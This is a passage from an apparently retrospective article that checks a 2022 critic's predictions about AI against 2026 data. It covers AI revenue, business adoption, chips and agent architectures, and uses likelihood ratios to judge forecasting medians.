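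AI that only gives advice is already a much bigger business than AI that buys things for people. Wahba cites an estimate from the consulting firm Kearney that Amazon's shopping assistant supported $12 billion of additional sales in 2025. ChatGPT alone has 1.2 billion weekly users, several times the "hundreds of millions" that Kokotajlo's story gave for all chatbots combined. The prediction that AI applications would stay in the twilight still holds for agents that buy things, but it has failed for AI applications in general.

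The commenter expected the AI industry to produce mainly headlines and have a small economic impact, but never said how to measure that impact, so the prediction can't be judged as worded. The industry's revenue is nevertheless very large. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025, to about $30 billion, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue was almost three times that amount in a single quarter of 2026.

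The effect on other businesses was much weaker. In McKinsey's survey of August 2026, 37% of firms reported any effect of AI on their profits, a share that had not grown. In July the Census Bureau put the share of American firms using AI at 22%. Both figures are also limited tests of the prediction, because "any effect" could be tiny or enormous, and a firm counts as a user whether it has given AI to one employee or to all of them. Still, AI has not yet transformed the economy if nearly four in five American firms don't use it.

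Kokotajlo told Asterisk that he had, if anything, slightly underestimated how far AI would spread. The commenter had rated the impact lower than the story depicted, which was the wrong direction for user numbers and AI companies' revenue.

### Smaller predictions in the critique

Before making the three predictions, the commenter went through the story year by year and raised objections, some of which can now be scored too.

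The commenter was right that AI propaganda would change society much more slowly than Kokotajlo had written. Kokotajlo had half conceded this in 2022, and in 2026 he said his prediction had basically missed. The commenter's explanation is less certain. They expected the public to grow cynical and so become partly immune, whereas Kokotajlo now suspects the change was slow because technology companies stopped openly taking political sides. He also thinks the effect could be larger than anyone outside those companies can see.

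The 2022 argument was partly right about chips. It held that chip production was more fragile than people think and was unlikely to cope with much more demand. In Kokotajlo's story, many new factories eased the shortage in 2024, but Collier pointed out that most of those factories were late and that the shortage grew worse. Even so, Nvidia's sales show that the industry supplied far more computing power than in 2022.

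They were wrong about "bureaucracies", systems that split work among several calls to a model, with one part checking another. They expected these to lose track of anything that needed much context, but such systems have become a standard way to build agents. One user answered the commenter's point about Copilot by saying that tools tend to turn into agents, and that user was also right.

The commenter's claim that AI lacked real understanding and would still lack it in 2026 cannot be scored. Kokotajlo expected understanding "in all the behaviorally relevant senses", but neither named a behaviour that would show it.

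### The claim about the median

The original remark was that the "median less wrong timeline" would clash with reality in the next few years. In surveys of LessWrong users, the median date for the singularity was 2042.5 and later 2040, and the median for AI that does experts' intellectual tasks was 2030. None of these dates has arrived.

The passage of time alone provides little evidence about who was right. Suppose that someone in January 2023 had a median of mid-2042 for the singularity and gave it the same chance of arriving in every year. They would have put about an 87% chance on its not arriving by the end of 2026. Even if a critic had been certain that it would not arrive by then, the likelihood ratio in the critic's favour would be at most 100/87, or about 1.15. A bystander who had trusted both equally would end up no more than 54% confident in the critic.

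For the question about experts' tasks, the same method starts from December 2023 with a median at the end of 2030. It gives a 74% chance that the event would not happen by the end of 2026 and a maximum ratio of 1.35. That ratio applies only if the event has not happened. The question is loosely worded, so a user could fairly argue that AI already does many of the tasks it describes. In that case the median was too late, and the forecast missed in the opposite direction from the one the commenter had in mind.

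The intermediate predictions matter more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a view with a median around 2040 gave a 50% chance that AI would finish weeks-long programming jobs by 2026, and that the commenter's view gave 15%. The success of Claude Opus 4.7 then favours the earlier median by a ratio of 3.3, far more than the 1.15 by which the absence of a singularity could favour the commenter's view. The weak results for shopping agents would favour the commenter's view only if people with a median around 2040 had expected those agents to be popular by now, and there is no sign that they had.

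The clash the commenter predicted has not happened. The narrower claim they could have made, that the census median would be at least ten years later by the end of 2026, also looks unlikely to come true, since the latest published median had moved slightly earlier. Another user in the thread insisted that transformative AI would arrive by 2028, and that forecast has two years left.

The commenter's best objection was about what would happen after 2026. They asked why AGI would soon follow from the world in Kokotajlo's story, and he answered that AI would speed up AI research. The world is now fairly close to the one in the story. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI is already speeding up AI research, which is some early evidence for his answer, though the METR figures behind the estimate are very uncertain.
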